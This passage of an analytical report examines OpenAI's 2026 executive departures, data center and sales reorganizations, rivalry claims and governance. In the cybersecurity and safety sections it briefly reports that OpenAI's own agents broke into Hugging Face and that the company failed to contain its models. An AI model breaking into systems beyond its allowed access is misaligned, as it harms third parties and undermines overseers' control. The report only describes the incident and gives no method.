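A salesperson who has had friendly meetings but never met the person who controls the budget should not count on the sale. When managers apply the same test to every deal, they can forecast revenue more accurately. Accurate forecasts matter more before an IPO, because investors in public companies punish businesses that miss their forecasts.

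Rajic also measures salespeople by early signs, such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations they have arranged, to predict within a few months who will succeed. A former colleague said those who fall short leave quickly. The approach could make OpenAI's sales more predictable, but could also drive out people who are good at the slow work of winning very large customers.

Rajic was more like Dresser than OpenAI's talk of a new phase implied. One of her former employees told Forlini that she, too, had pushed for reliable and detailed sales reports. Another source said she traveled constantly to meet customers, "almost like the most senior salesperson" in an organization of about 1,200 people. OpenAI expected Rajic to travel often too. The clearest difference is that he had already built this kind of system at fast-growing companies, while Dresser had spent more than a decade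 at the much larger Salesforce.

Rajic's background in cybersecurity was another attraction because OpenAI wanted to sell companies more protection against hacking through a program called Daybreak, which it expanded on 10 August. IT之家 reported that Brockman said Rajic's experience mattered more now that businesses were deciding how to use and defend against models with strong hacking abilities. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. The break-in showed potential customers both that they needed better defenses and that OpenAI had failed to contain its own models. Brockman continued his push into cybersecurity, which The Information was still reporting on in November.

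### Rebuilding the sales team

OpenAI also brought in Chad Peets and the firm RPT Partners to help build its sales organization. RPT advises founders and boards on sales strategy and marketing, according to its website as quoted by The Stack, while The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* describes it as a firm that recruits sales leaders. The Next Web article argues that companies happy with their sales teams do not hire people to rebuild them. That is a little too strong, since a company growing this fast would need more sales managers anyway. But together with Dresser's removal, the hiring of Peets and RPT suggests that Brockman wanted to change more than one job.

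In the same week, IBM agreed to sell industry-specific AI products jointly with OpenAI and to build OpenAI's models into more of its own software, according to *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026). The deal gave OpenAI a way to reach IBM's customers while its own sales team was changing.

Sales had already lost Barret Zoph, the researcher who returned from Thinking Machines Lab in January, became head of enterprise sales and left again in June. A week after Dresser's exit, Kaylin Voss resigned as head of sales for the Americas. She had been at OpenAI for five months and, like Dresser, had come from Slack. Forlini had interviewed her a month earlier about her plan to organize customers by industry, with groups for telecommunications, retail and manufacturing.

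Voss went back to Salesforce, Slack's parent company. On 26 August, 界面新闻's *OpenAI又一位销售高管将重返Salesforce* (2026) reported that another sales executive who had worked at Slack would soon do the same. OpenAI had recruited heavily from Salesforce, and part of that group was now leaving with the executive who had connected them.

Rajic recruited from his network. On 17 September OpenAI announced that Brian McCarthy would become vice president of worldwide sales, a new position. McCarthy had worked for Rajic at AppDynamics and more recently led sales at Cursor, a coding tool company that SpaceX bought in August. A source told Forlini that Rajic had also hired Mark Fleming and Jaime Patel from the data company Snowflake, where both held senior jobs in business sales. McCarthy is likely to be especially useful in competing with Anthropic, because he sold a coding product to the same kinds of customers.

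Brockman defended the turnover in a CNBC interview on 17 August. He said it was not unusual and drew attention only because people watched OpenAI so closely, according to 华尔街见闻. "I’m a constant, Sam is a constant," he said. That was true of the company as a whole, but Brockman had been in charge of sales for only about six weeks. Current and former sales employees told Forlini that years of constant change had exhausted them. One source wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months.

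## August to December: data center leadership is divided and later changes follow

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in the week after the company announced Dresser's exit. The Wall Street Journal first reported his departure on Monday 24 August, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Neither the company nor Malone gave a reason, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. By then, other executives had taken over his work.

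Malone had been responsible for OpenAI's data center strategy since March 2025. *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that he had worked on data centers and hardware at Google for almost 12 years and then spent nearly five at Meta. He joined OpenAI two months after it announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Stargate's target was 10 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

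### Why data centers matter to OpenAI

Computing power is OpenAI's largest cost. The company had raised its expected spending on it through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职* (2026). The higher figure averages $150 billion a year over five years, nearly four times OpenAI's annualized revenue in August. Some outlets still used the lower figure in October, so the increase is less certain than the original target.

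TechCrunch considered this investment OpenAI's main advantage over competitors such as Anthropic, so it found Malone's unexplained exit striking, according to Сизов's Ukrainian version of its article. But newly contracted sites take a long time to provide computing power, and researchers already needed chips, which OpenAI had been rationing all year.

Building a data center requires land, permits, a grid connection and contracts that can last a decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* argued that losing a head of data centers does more damage than losing a head of sales, because individuals hold the relationships with utilities, planners and builders. Electricity had become such a large part of the work that OpenAI advertised in August for someone to lead power trading.

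### Katti takes charge and the Stargate leaders leave

Brockman oversaw the expansion of OpenAI's computing before 2026, and several infrastructure managers originally reported directly to him. In November 2025 OpenAI hired Sachin Katti, the chief technology and AI officer of the chipmaker Intel, to work under him. Katti had spent much of his career in academia and liked to say he had never had a real job before Intel, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026).

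The Information reported in *OpenAI Names New Infrastructure Leaders Following Stargate Strategy Shift* that OpenAI then divided its computing staff into three groups. One worked on the technical design of data centers, another on partnerships with cloud providers and chip companies, and the third managed the facilities. Oladimeji dates this division to March 2026, when Katti took over Stargate. According to gmt8press (2026), several managers who had reported to Brockman now reported to Katti, including Peter Hoeschele, a member of the original Stargate team.

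On 9 April, The Information's *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* reported that Hoeschele had left and that two colleagues were about to leave. They were Anuj Saharan, who helped lead the computing staff, and Shamez Hemani (spelled Shameez in some reports), whose work covered business development and computing strategy. All three were going to Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026).

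A fourth manager, infrastructure chief Keith Heyde, left in the first part of the year. One later report counts Heyde instead of Saharan among the three who went to Meta, but Bloomberg and The Information both name Saharan, citing people who knew about the moves at the time.

OpenAI did not plan to replace Hoeschele directly and might divide parts of his work among the remaining leaders, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*. He may have left because of his new boss, since he quit within weeks of that change. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to build and run its own data centers, which he had joined Stargate to carry out. Meta was also recruiting hard for the same kind of work, and a good offer could largely explain why three people left together for one employer.

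### How OpenAI divided Malone's job

Malone stayed for about four more months. He too moved from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti, according to the Wall Street Journal, and at least three people took over parts of his work. Some of that work was reassigned again in October.

| Work | Early 2026 | August 2026 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a whole | Greg Brockman, then Sachin Katti | Sachin Katti | Uday Ruddarraju |
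| Data center team | Chris Malone | Uday Ruddarraju | Uday Ruddarraju |
| Construction and delivery of sites | Chris Malone | Brent Mayo | No change reported |
| Data center engineering | Chris Malone | Spas Lazarov, formerly of Apple | No change reported |

TechRadar counted these three successors "plus an unnamed CTO for computing capacity", and The Next Web thought the CTO's name would be the first thing to watch for. The CTO was Ruddarraju, one of the three successors, so TechRadar counted him twice. He had announced his appointment on LinkedIn more than a month before, as Kulkarni (2026) reported on 19 July in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*.

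In that post Ruddarraju described a job that included building data centers, with the "civil, mechanical, and electrical engineering" they require, according to Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?* The heavy overlap with Malone's work is good evidence that OpenAI was reducing Malone's role before he left, not just reassigning his duties afterwards.

OpenAI told TechCrunch much the same thing but did not mention Malone. The company said that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure teams so that they could keep up with the size and speed of the work. It also praised the "strong, deeply experienced data center team" that remained, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI data centres chief Chris Malone exits amid executive departures*.

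The word "recently" doesn't fit a change made in March very well. The three groups from March also don't match the jobs that Ruddarraju, Mayo and Lazarov held in August, because one group handled commercial partnerships and none of these executives did. OpenAI therefore probably reorganized its infrastructure twice, once in March and again around July, when Ruddarraju was promoted. Malone could have moved under Katti either time.

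Sizov's article presents the exit as unsurprising, since a senior manager may well leave after a sudden drop of several levels. Reporters documented a drop of one level. Malone had one person between him and Altman before the change and two afterwards, or three if he ended up under Ruddarraju. Losing most of his job was surely the bigger blow. Still, the link between these changes and his exit is an inference from the order of events, and he may have had other reasons for leaving.

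### Whether the building plans changed

OpenAI can get computing power in three main ways. It can build its own data center, which gives it the most control but takes the longest and ties up the most money. It can also lease a whole facility that another company has financed, or rent servers from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Oracle, which owns and runs the equipment.

OpenAI's largest change of plan came before any of these people left. According to gmt8press, the company gave up on building and operating its own data centers in 2025 because of trouble with financing and with the structure of its joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle. It then relied mainly on renting. The Information attributed the March reorganization to the decision to rent more servers.

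Around the time of the April exits, OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, a large data center project in Britain, and some projects at its main site in Abilene, Texas, according to Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift*. None of the coverage attributes the pauses to the departures of Hoeschele and the others. Costs were rising, and OpenAI was already changing its strategy. The Abilene site as a whole was still under construction in August.

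When Malone left, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was reviving plans to lease entire facilities and that other people were leading this effort. OpenAI had been renting servers since the previous year, so leasing whole buildings would give it more control over its data centers than it had before. The Next Web, which described a turn from construction to procurement, and TechRadar, which called the change a major strategic shift, therefore probably had the direction wrong. OpenAI was also still willing to lead construction. A $30 billion site in Georgia was the first that it had designed and led itself, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*.

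The biggest lease was well under way by the time Malone left. On 17 August, the Monday of his last week, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to support a campus in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion in rent and power payments, so it would have to cover them if OpenAI could not. A deal like that takes more than a few days to negotiate, so Malone's exit cannot have caused the return to leasing. The change may, however, have helped to shrink his job.

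### Ruddarraju replaces Katti

On 14 October, Katti announced that he was leaving OpenAI "to build something new", Kumar (2026) reported in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*. His last day was to be 15 November, after which he would stay on as an adviser. He had been at OpenAI for about a year and had run Stargate for seven months.

Ruddarraju took over the whole organization. The managers under Katti kept their jobs, according to Constantin, so the change mainly put computing and infrastructure back under one executive. Infrastructure teams already reported to Brockman at the end of August, and Ruddarraju presumably does too. Sottiaux, the head of ChatGPT, had joked to TechCrunch that everyone at OpenAI ultimately reports to Brockman.

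Ruddarraju's background is more technical than the job he inherited. He ran infrastructure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until July 2025 and worked on training its Grok 3 model with 100,000 chips. Katti had also managed the commercial partnerships, and Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that he would now have to spend more time on them. Katti's farewell post listed nine partners, including Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Several of them compete with one another or with OpenAI.

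Katti said OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts of new capacity over the past year, as much as the original Stargate plan called for over four years. "Secured" presumably means that OpenAI has signed contracts, not that the chips are running. If he is right, the turnover among infrastructure leaders had not stopped the company from making deals. Any effect on construction will take longer to see, because a task that nobody followed up in 2026 might cause a site to miss its grid connection date in 2027 or 2028.

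At the same time, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's work on its own chips, took over GPT-Infra, a smaller responsibility that Katti had held since July. This new business uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as designing semiconductors, and Katti wrote that it had gone from an idea to having customers and partners in three months. The move looks sensible, since Ho's engineers do the kind of work that GPT-Infra is meant to help with.

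### The robotics team is broken up

In November, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to other teams, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Fortune, 13 November). Shao attributed the decision to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots, at a time when OpenAI's general AI models were starting to run robots. If a model that understands pictures and instructions can also control a machine, OpenAI has less reason to keep a separate group developing models just for robots.

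OpenAI had already dispersed the mission alignment team and most of OpenAI for Science in a similar way. The company still seems to want robotics, unlike Sora, and has changed its mind about who should work on it. But robotics no longer has its own team to argue for chips when Chen and Pachocki rank projects.

OpenAI was still reorganizing in the autumn, while The Information was also reporting a conflict over safety. Neither the infrastructure change nor the robotics change gave a new job to any of the nine people who led the company in January. That makes these months look calmer than the spring and summer, but they may not have been, because reporters pay most attention when a well-known executive leaves. The robotics change involved no such exit and became public through a Fortune exclusive.

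## How many reorganizations there were, and how far rivalry explains them

The count of OpenAI's reorganizations comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in mid-August that there had been nearly half a dozen since January. A third Chinese summary, 环球网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼加紧筹备IPO之际* (2026), gives nearly six, as 凤凰网科技 does, so the "nearly five" in 龙's version is probably a mistake. The difference matters little, because most English readers would take "nearly half a dozen" to mean about five. British coverage in September put the number at more than five, which could include a later change or reflect different rounding.

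None of the three summaries lists the reorganizations or explains what the newspaper counted as one, so the only way to check the number is to examine the changes themselves.

### Counting the changes

A reorganization here means a change in which executives or teams are responsible for what, or in whom they report to. Replacing someone who leaves with a successor in the same job does not count, which excludes Rajic replacing Dresser in August. Scandinaro's appointment in February is also excluded because it filled a post OpenAI had advertised, as is Simo's March speech about side quests, which changed the company's priorities but not who reported to whom.

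A change counts as company-wide in the table if it altered the duties of at least two of the nine people who led OpenAI in January. The other changes took place inside one department or team.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Scope | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early February | OpenAI breaks up the mission alignment team | One team | Routine, according to OpenAI |
| March | OpenAI divides its computing staff into three groups; Katti takes over Stargate | One department | Decision to rent more servers |
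| 24 March | Altman hands safety to Chen and security to Brockman | Company-wide | Altman wants to concentrate on capital and data centers |
| 3 April | Brockman, Kwon, Friar and Dresser take on duties from Simo and Lightcap | Company-wide | Simo's illness; Lightcap's move to special projects |
| 17 April | OpenAI disperses its science group | One team | Fewer separate products |
| 15 May | ChatGPT, Codex and the API merge under Brockman | Company-wide | One product built around agents |
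| Early July | Safety teams move under Glaese | One department | Faster model releases |
| 9 July | Brockman, Friar and Kwon reportedly divide Simo's duties | Company-wide | Simo's illness |
| Around July | Three executives take over parts of Malone's data center job | One department | Scale and pace of construction |
| End of July | The Preparedness team loses its dedicated head | One team | Streamlining; closer ties to research |
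| October | Ruddarraju takes over all infrastructure; Ho takes over GPT-Infra | One department | Katti's departure |
| November | OpenAI disbands its robotics team | One team | New thinking about how to build robots |

By mid-August there had been four company-wide changes, or ten counting smaller ones. The easiest way to reach the *Financial Times* figure of five is to add the July safety change to the four, since it affected every safety team and received a lot of coverage. By early December there had still been four company-wide changes, but the total including smaller ones had risen to twelve.

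A few of these entries are debatable. The July infrastructure entry is an inference, because OpenAI never announced a separate change. The October change would be an ordinary succession, except that Ruddarraju combined Katti's job with his own and GPT-Infra went to someone else. One could also reasonably count the changes of 3 April, 15 May and 9 July as one long replacement of Simo, which would leave only two company-wide reorganizations in the year.

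The newspaper's number is therefore fair, but some employees may have felt that there were more reorganizations. Salespeople, for example, began the year under Dresser, who reported to Lightcap, who reported to Simo. From April, Dresser reported to Simo, who was on leave. Brockman took over sales in July, and Rajic replaced Dresser in August. Salespeople therefore had four chains of command in less than eight months, although one of the changes was only a succession.

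### Why totals of departures differ

Outlets disagree even more about how many people left. 智东西 counted at least 11 departures and two job changes between April and 13 July. In late August, the podcast episode *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* listed only seven departures since April, although Lightcap and Dresser had announced their exits after 智东西's count.

The lists differ mostly in which ranks they cover. 智东西 included several people the podcast left out: the three Stargate managers who went to Meta, Joanne Jang of OpenAI Labs, and Heidecke and Achiam from the safety side. The podcast did include Kate Rouch, who had given up the top marketing job but hoped to return. 智东西 counted Lightcap as one of two people who had changed jobs, because he was still at OpenAI in July.

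The count also depends on the starting date. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) counted more than a dozen departures between January and 28 August. Сизов, following TechCrunch, gave the same figure for an unspecified recent period and included the heads of several teams. Both counts are cautious, and adding researchers such as Tworek and sales managers such as Voss brings the total to about 20 by the end of August.

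A total like this also counts people who ran half the company the same as people who ran a small group. By the end of August, three of the nine leaders from January (Simo, Lightcap and Dresser) had left or announced that they were leaving. All three worked on the business side. Altman, Brockman, Chen, Pachocki, Friar and Kwon were still in place.

### Who gained and who left

Brockman gained far more than anyone else. In January he ran no part of the commercial business, but by August he ran products and sales as well as infrastructure. The Verge wrote that he had quietly become the big boss in day-to-day operations, and that his responsibilities grew with every departure, according to Parekh.

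Some of these responsibilities reached Brockman indirectly. Lightcap's sales duties went to Dresser in April, and when she left, Brockman was already in charge of the whole revenue organization. Hayden Field, the Verge reporter who was the podcast's guest, thought he had filled gaps as people changed jobs or left for various reasons, rather than followed a "master plan". Her explanation fits the April changes, when Simo's illness created the largest gap, better than those in August, when Brockman reportedly told Dresser her time was ending.

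Long service at OpenAI seems to have helped executives. Chen took on responsibility for safety, and Kwon took on government work, marketing and some of Simo's former duties. Like Brockman, both had been at OpenAI before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Simo and Dresser, who left, had arrived only in 2025. Lightcap, who had been there since 2018, does not fit this pattern, and neither does Friar, who joined in 2024 but gained duties. Field said that Altman learned in 2023 whom he could trust, and that Brockman had proved his loyalty by resigning at once.

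According to 凤凰网科技, people inside OpenAI had also noticed the pattern of vague new jobs followed by departures, and found it unsettling. The *Financial Times* gives three examples: Lightcap announced his exit four months after moving to special projects, Achiam left about five months after becoming chief futurist, and Weil left roughly half a year after giving up the job of chief product officer.

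Achiam is the best example of someone with a vague job, since he himself called his new job experimental. Lightcap had a large, well-defined project in DeployCo, though the rest of his portfolio was vaguer. Weil is a poor example because he had a team, a clear subject and a released product, and he left when OpenAI dispersed the team.

Most of the other departures do not fit this pattern. Dresser's job had grown in April. Heidecke kept his job until OpenAI put a new manager above him, and Malone lost most of his work without getting a new title. Tworek left his existing job after a dispute, and Peebles left because OpenAI had closed his product. Other people changed jobs and stayed, including Scandinaro, who gave up the Preparedness team for a narrower assignment, and Turley, who gave up ChatGPT for business products. A move to special projects was a reason to suspect that someone might leave,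 but a new job in general was not a reliable sign of a coming departure.

### How good the evidence of rivalry is

The claims of rivalry vary a great deal in quality. Several of them are also about something other than executives competing with each other.

| Claim | Basis | How well supported | Rivalry between executives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives compete for Altman's attention | One unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's internal politics | Weakly | Yes |
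| Simo still "pulls the strings" | The same person | Weakly | Yes |
| Simo talks to staff almost every day | Two unnamed people close to OpenAI | Moderately | Not necessarily |
| Altman leaves Friar out of some financial meetings | The Information's reporting in April | Moderately | Partly; they disagreed about the IPO and spending |
| Employees made Brockman back down | Internal Slack messages obtained by Semafor | Well | No; it was staff against an executive |
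| A conflict over AI safety in November | The Information's reporting | Moderately | Unclear |

The *Financial Times* claim that executives competed for Altman's attention comes from a single person, according to summaries by 凤凰网科技 and 环球网. Neither summary names the executives or describes an occasion when they competed. OpenAI's reply about its unusual pace does not address the claim.

The claim is plausible, since executives compete for the chief executive's time at most large companies. OpenAI's executives also had scarce computing power to fight over. Field said every executive there had run into problems dividing it, because the research side sometimes felt shortchanged and the product side wanted all of it. But Chen had described people lobbying him, not Altman, for chips. By August, Brockman ran products and sales, so managers in both areas had at least as much reason to seek his attention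 as Altman's. The claim's only source may have been describing an earlier period, or a contest over larger questions that only Altman could settle.

**Simo's influence.** The person who described the competition also said that Simo was still controlling things from behind the scenes. Two people close to OpenAI said only that she remained active and talked to staff nearly every day. OpenAI said she was carrying out her advisory role as planned.

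Daily conversations are a lot for a part-time adviser recovering from a serious illness. However, Simo had run half the company, and the app OpenAI released on the day she stepped down was her project, so her successors must have had many questions. The article's portrayal of her as in control behind the scenes is also somewhat at odds with its account of Brockman filling the gap she left. She may have kept some influence, but not the authority to hire people, set budgets or decide which products to build.

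The Information reported in early April that Friar doubted OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2026, while Altman wanted to do so as early as the fourth quarter. She also worried that slowing revenue growth might not support his $600 billion plan for servers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*. Because of the tensions, she had been excluded from important discussions about infrastructure and raising capital.

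Her concern was reasonable, and raising it before an IPO was part of her job as chief financial officer. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI’s Executives Divided on its IPO?* gives the plan's length as five years, or $120 billion a year, about five times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. It also cites predictions that the company would burn more than $200 billion before generating cash.

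Peers wrote in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera*, in The Information's daily briefing, that Altman was keeping Friar away from important meetings and had "demoted" her to work under a subordinate. He thought she might well be replaced. "Demoted" is a little misleading, because Friar and Lightcap both stopped reporting directly to Altman when Simo arrived in August 2025. Friar's exclusion from meetings is better evidence of a personal problem between her and Altman, because the company's structure does not explain why a finance chief would miss discussions of its largest expense.

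Many outlets have repeated the story, including 智东西 in July. The Outlook Business and Peers versions both go back to The Information's reporting, so they should count as one source.

Peers was right that OpenAI's management would change before an IPO, but wrong so far about Friar. She reportedly took over part of Simo's job in July, and she was still speaking to investors for the company in August. People familiar with the IPO told the *Financial Times* that it would probably slip to 2027, which is closer to what Friar wanted. She seems to have had less success on computing, since OpenAI reportedly raised its spending plan to about $750 billion. The disagreement affected her access to Altman, but it was about money and timing, and nothing suggests that she wanted anyone else's job.

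The best-documented conflict was a June dispute between Brockman and OpenAI's staff over his political donations. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts in US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or moratoriums on new data centers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed it.

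On 1 June, Kwon showed employees a preview of a blog post about OpenAI's views on AI policy and politics. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructed the dispute for Semafor from internal Slack messages. Two days before that article appeared, the New York Times had reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support for the super PAC after intense criticism. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million and called the super PAC "so much of a distraction".

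Slack messages are much better evidence than an unnamed person's general impression because they record what people wrote at the time. They show that Brockman's power was limited even while he was taking over most of the company. The employees won only a partial victory, because half of the money had already gone to the super PAC and the reports of his reversal came about four months after Kwon's preview, only weeks before the midterm elections.

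In August, before the messages became public, Field predicted that Brockman's politics would hurt him inside OpenAI. She was thinking mainly of another donation, $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Altman had said that Brockman's political giving was personal, but Field thought OpenAI would find it harder to distance itself from that giving now that Brockman ran daily operations.

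This was a serious conflict, but no other executive is known to have used it to gain anything. Kwon's role was to present the company's position to staff. The conflict therefore provides little evidence about rivalry among top executives, though it suggests that ordinary employees could still change what a very powerful executive did.

The Information's November report connected Brockman's push into cybersecurity with what its headline called "a Showdown Over AI Safety". The headline does not identify the other side, which could have been another executive or safety staff. The conflict could have been about one model's release or the company's whole approach. The report deserves some weight because its specific account of Brockman's call to Dresser fits the other evidence about her exit.

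There had been signs of such a conflict since the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that the situation was somewhat frightening and that getting safety right was urgent. Another described a growing sense of responsibility and a fear that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, according to 凤凰网科技. An argument between leaders over what the company's models might do would matter more than one over who was closest to Altman, and treating it as office politics would be misleading.

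The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails and private journal entries from the company's early years. Field said they showed Brockman and Sutskever questioning why Altman cared so much about being chief executive and how this related to his political ambitions. In his journal, Brockman wrote about wanting to be in charge and asked, "What will get me to a billion dollars?"

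The documents are authentic evidence that Brockman was ambitious and did not always agree with Altman. But he wrote them many years before the events of 2026, and he had since given up his job to support Altman against the board. Field thought Brockman would be happy to become chief executive if Altman moved to a role such as chairman, but she did not report that Brockman was trying to make this happen.

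### Rivalry compared with other explanations

Illness explains more of the company-wide changes than anything else. Simo's leave caused much of the April reorganization, and her decision not to return caused the one on 9 July. Her leave also made the May change possible, since Brockman was already standing in for her. The Star-Telegram reported that her absence created a "leadership vacuum" and raised questions among investors and employees. Brockman, rather than a new recruit, ended up with most of her job, most likely because Altman trusts him and he has experience building products.

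Strategy explains most of the rest. OpenAI wanted fewer projects, a single main product and more business customers, and it moved people around to pursue each of these aims. Axios attributed the changes more to strategy than to the general restlessness of AI researchers. 智东西 similarly saw the departures as a consequence of OpenAI's earlier decisions about which projects should get money and chips. Peebles, for example, left after OpenAI closed Sora.

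Competition with Anthropic made this more urgent. In May, Parekh described OpenAI's reorganizations as part of an effort to go public before Anthropic, whose success with programmers and companies had sharpened OpenAI's focus. Altman later told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company", and included product direction among them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Concern about product direction would have been a good reason for him to change who ran the products.

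His admission also somewhat supports the idea that people lost their jobs because of poor performance. But a bad strategy is not necessarily the fault of the executives who left, and Altman had approved the main decisions himself. Dresser is the only senior executive for whom there is much evidence of this explanation, and even in her case the sales figures are ambiguous.

A source told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", a popular Silicon Valley phrase for founders who handle the details of a business directly instead of leaving them to hired managers. He was meeting more customers and teams than ever and hoped to build a leadership group that could overtake Anthropic in sales to companies. This explains Dresser's exit better than rivalry does, because she and Brockman were not competing for the same post. He was her boss and wanted someone else in her job.

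The planned IPO explains the exits less well than OpenAI suggested when it called them part of a streamlining before the listing. Field's sources, who study technology IPOs, agreed that companies often change their top executives before going public, but said it was unusual for so many to leave in such a short time because it looks bad to investors. 智东西 also called the number and range of departures rare, even for Silicon Valley.

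Field also suggested that leaving senior jobs empty would improve the accounts. The savings could be substantial for an ordinary startup, but even very generous executive pay would be tiny beside the more than $100 billion a year OpenAI was planning to spend on computing. OpenAI also hired expensive people during the same months, including Rajic. The IPO probably mattered more because it put pressure on everyone to produce reliable revenue and a simple explanation of what the company does.

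TechCentral.ie reported that the turnover was worrying investors and that some outside observers blamed it on a "pressure cooker" culture. This explanation is compatible with rivalry, since people under pressure quarrel more, but pressure can also lead people to leave because they are tired, ill or tempted by an easier job elsewhere.

On present evidence, rivalry is a minor cause of the reorganizations. The clearest conflict between two senior people is Tworek's dispute with Pachocki in January, which ended with Tworek leaving but led to no reorganization. Friar's disagreement with Altman may have reduced her influence for some months, but she then gained duties. A contest for Altman's attention is not the best-supported cause of any of the twelve changes in the table.

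This conclusion could change. OpenAI supplied many of the reasons in the table, and no company would announce that it had reorganized because two executives disliked each other. Rivalry may also have affected details such as the July decision to give parts of Simo's job to Friar and Kwon but not to Dresser. There is no public account of how that decision was made. But outlets with good sources inside OpenAI, including WIRED, The Information and The Verge, mostly gave other explanations for the same changes.

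### Brockman's defense and the frustration of staff

Brockman said on CNBC on 17 August, two days after the *Financial Times* story, that the departures had caused a fuss because of the attention OpenAI gets, according to *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). He also argued that OpenAI had been through "different eras" with different leaders and was stronger for it, calling it "a very resilient organization".

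He is right that OpenAI gets unusual attention, since few companies' regional sales managers make the news when they resign. But attention cannot explain why three of the nine people who led OpenAI in January had left or were leaving by the end of August. Field thought his statement was mostly what an executive in his position had to say. She accepted that losing Brockman or Altman would have mattered more than losing any of the others, but pointed out that long-serving people such as Lightcap were leaving too, not just recent arrivals.

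His point about resilience has more support, because OpenAI kept growing and releasing products despite any harm the reorganizations did. Its annualized revenue rose by about two-thirds between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and it released GPT-5.6 and the combined ChatGPT app during the most turbulent weeks of the year.

The strain on employees is better documented than the rivalry. According to 凤凰网科技, two people told the *Financial Times* that employees were exhausted and saw the company's purchase of their shares that summer as a way out. Some staff thought the management changes showed that the company was not working properly at a critical time. Because some employees had just received more than $10 million, OpenAI could not rely on money alone to keep them through another reorganization.

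## Who can check OpenAI's leaders, and what a stock market listing would change

Brockman oversaw more than half of OpenAI by December 2026, with responsibility for computing infrastructure, engineering, product, design, revenue and marketing, according to a *Financial Times* profile published on 8 December (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*). The profile described him as Altman's de facto deputy and most plausible successor. OpenAI has announced no succession plan. On the day the profile appeared, an interviewer asked Brockman whether the company might have a new chief executive before it went public, and he didn't answer either way.

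The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now* had made a similar case in August. In TechCrunch's *'The world seems to be ready'*, Sottiaux talked about working for Brockman. His joke that everyone reports to Brockman is close to the truth for people who build or sell products, but as far as is publicly known, researchers and safety staff still report up to Altman without going through Brockman.

### How Altman and Brockman divide the company

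| Area | Executive in charge | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Products, engineering and design | Thibault Sottiaux and others | Brockman |
| Sales | Dali Rajic | Brockman |
| Data centers and computing | Uday Ruddarraju | Presumably Brockman |
| Marketing | Unclear | Brockman |
| Research | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki | Altman |
| Safety | Mia Glaese | Chen |
| Finance | Sarah Friar | Unclear since Simo left |
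| Strategy and government work | Jason Kwon | Unclear since Simo left |

Marketing must have moved to Brockman's side in the eight months after April, when the interim marketing chief reported to Kwon.

"More than half" could refer to employees or to money. The Information put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,500 in July, half of which would be about 2,250 people. His share of the spending is probably much larger, because computing is the company's biggest cost.

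Altman remains responsible for research, fundraising and the company's overall direction. Field said in *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that Altman had only a few direct reports and preferred long-term questions to daily operations. Brockman told Lichtenberg's colleague that he and Altman still speak about six times a day, for a couple of minutes at a time, as they did when OpenAI began.

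This division does protect safety staff in one way. Suppose Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, wants another month to test a model that Sottiaux wants to put into ChatGPT. Jain reports up through Glaese and Chen, while Sottiaux reports up through Brockman, so only Altman has authority over both. Brockman, the executive responsible for revenue, therefore can't overrule Jain on his own. But if Altman sides with him, only the board can still stop the launch.

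### Who can dismiss them

The current rules date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. They agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments. The steps for removing a leader are as follows:

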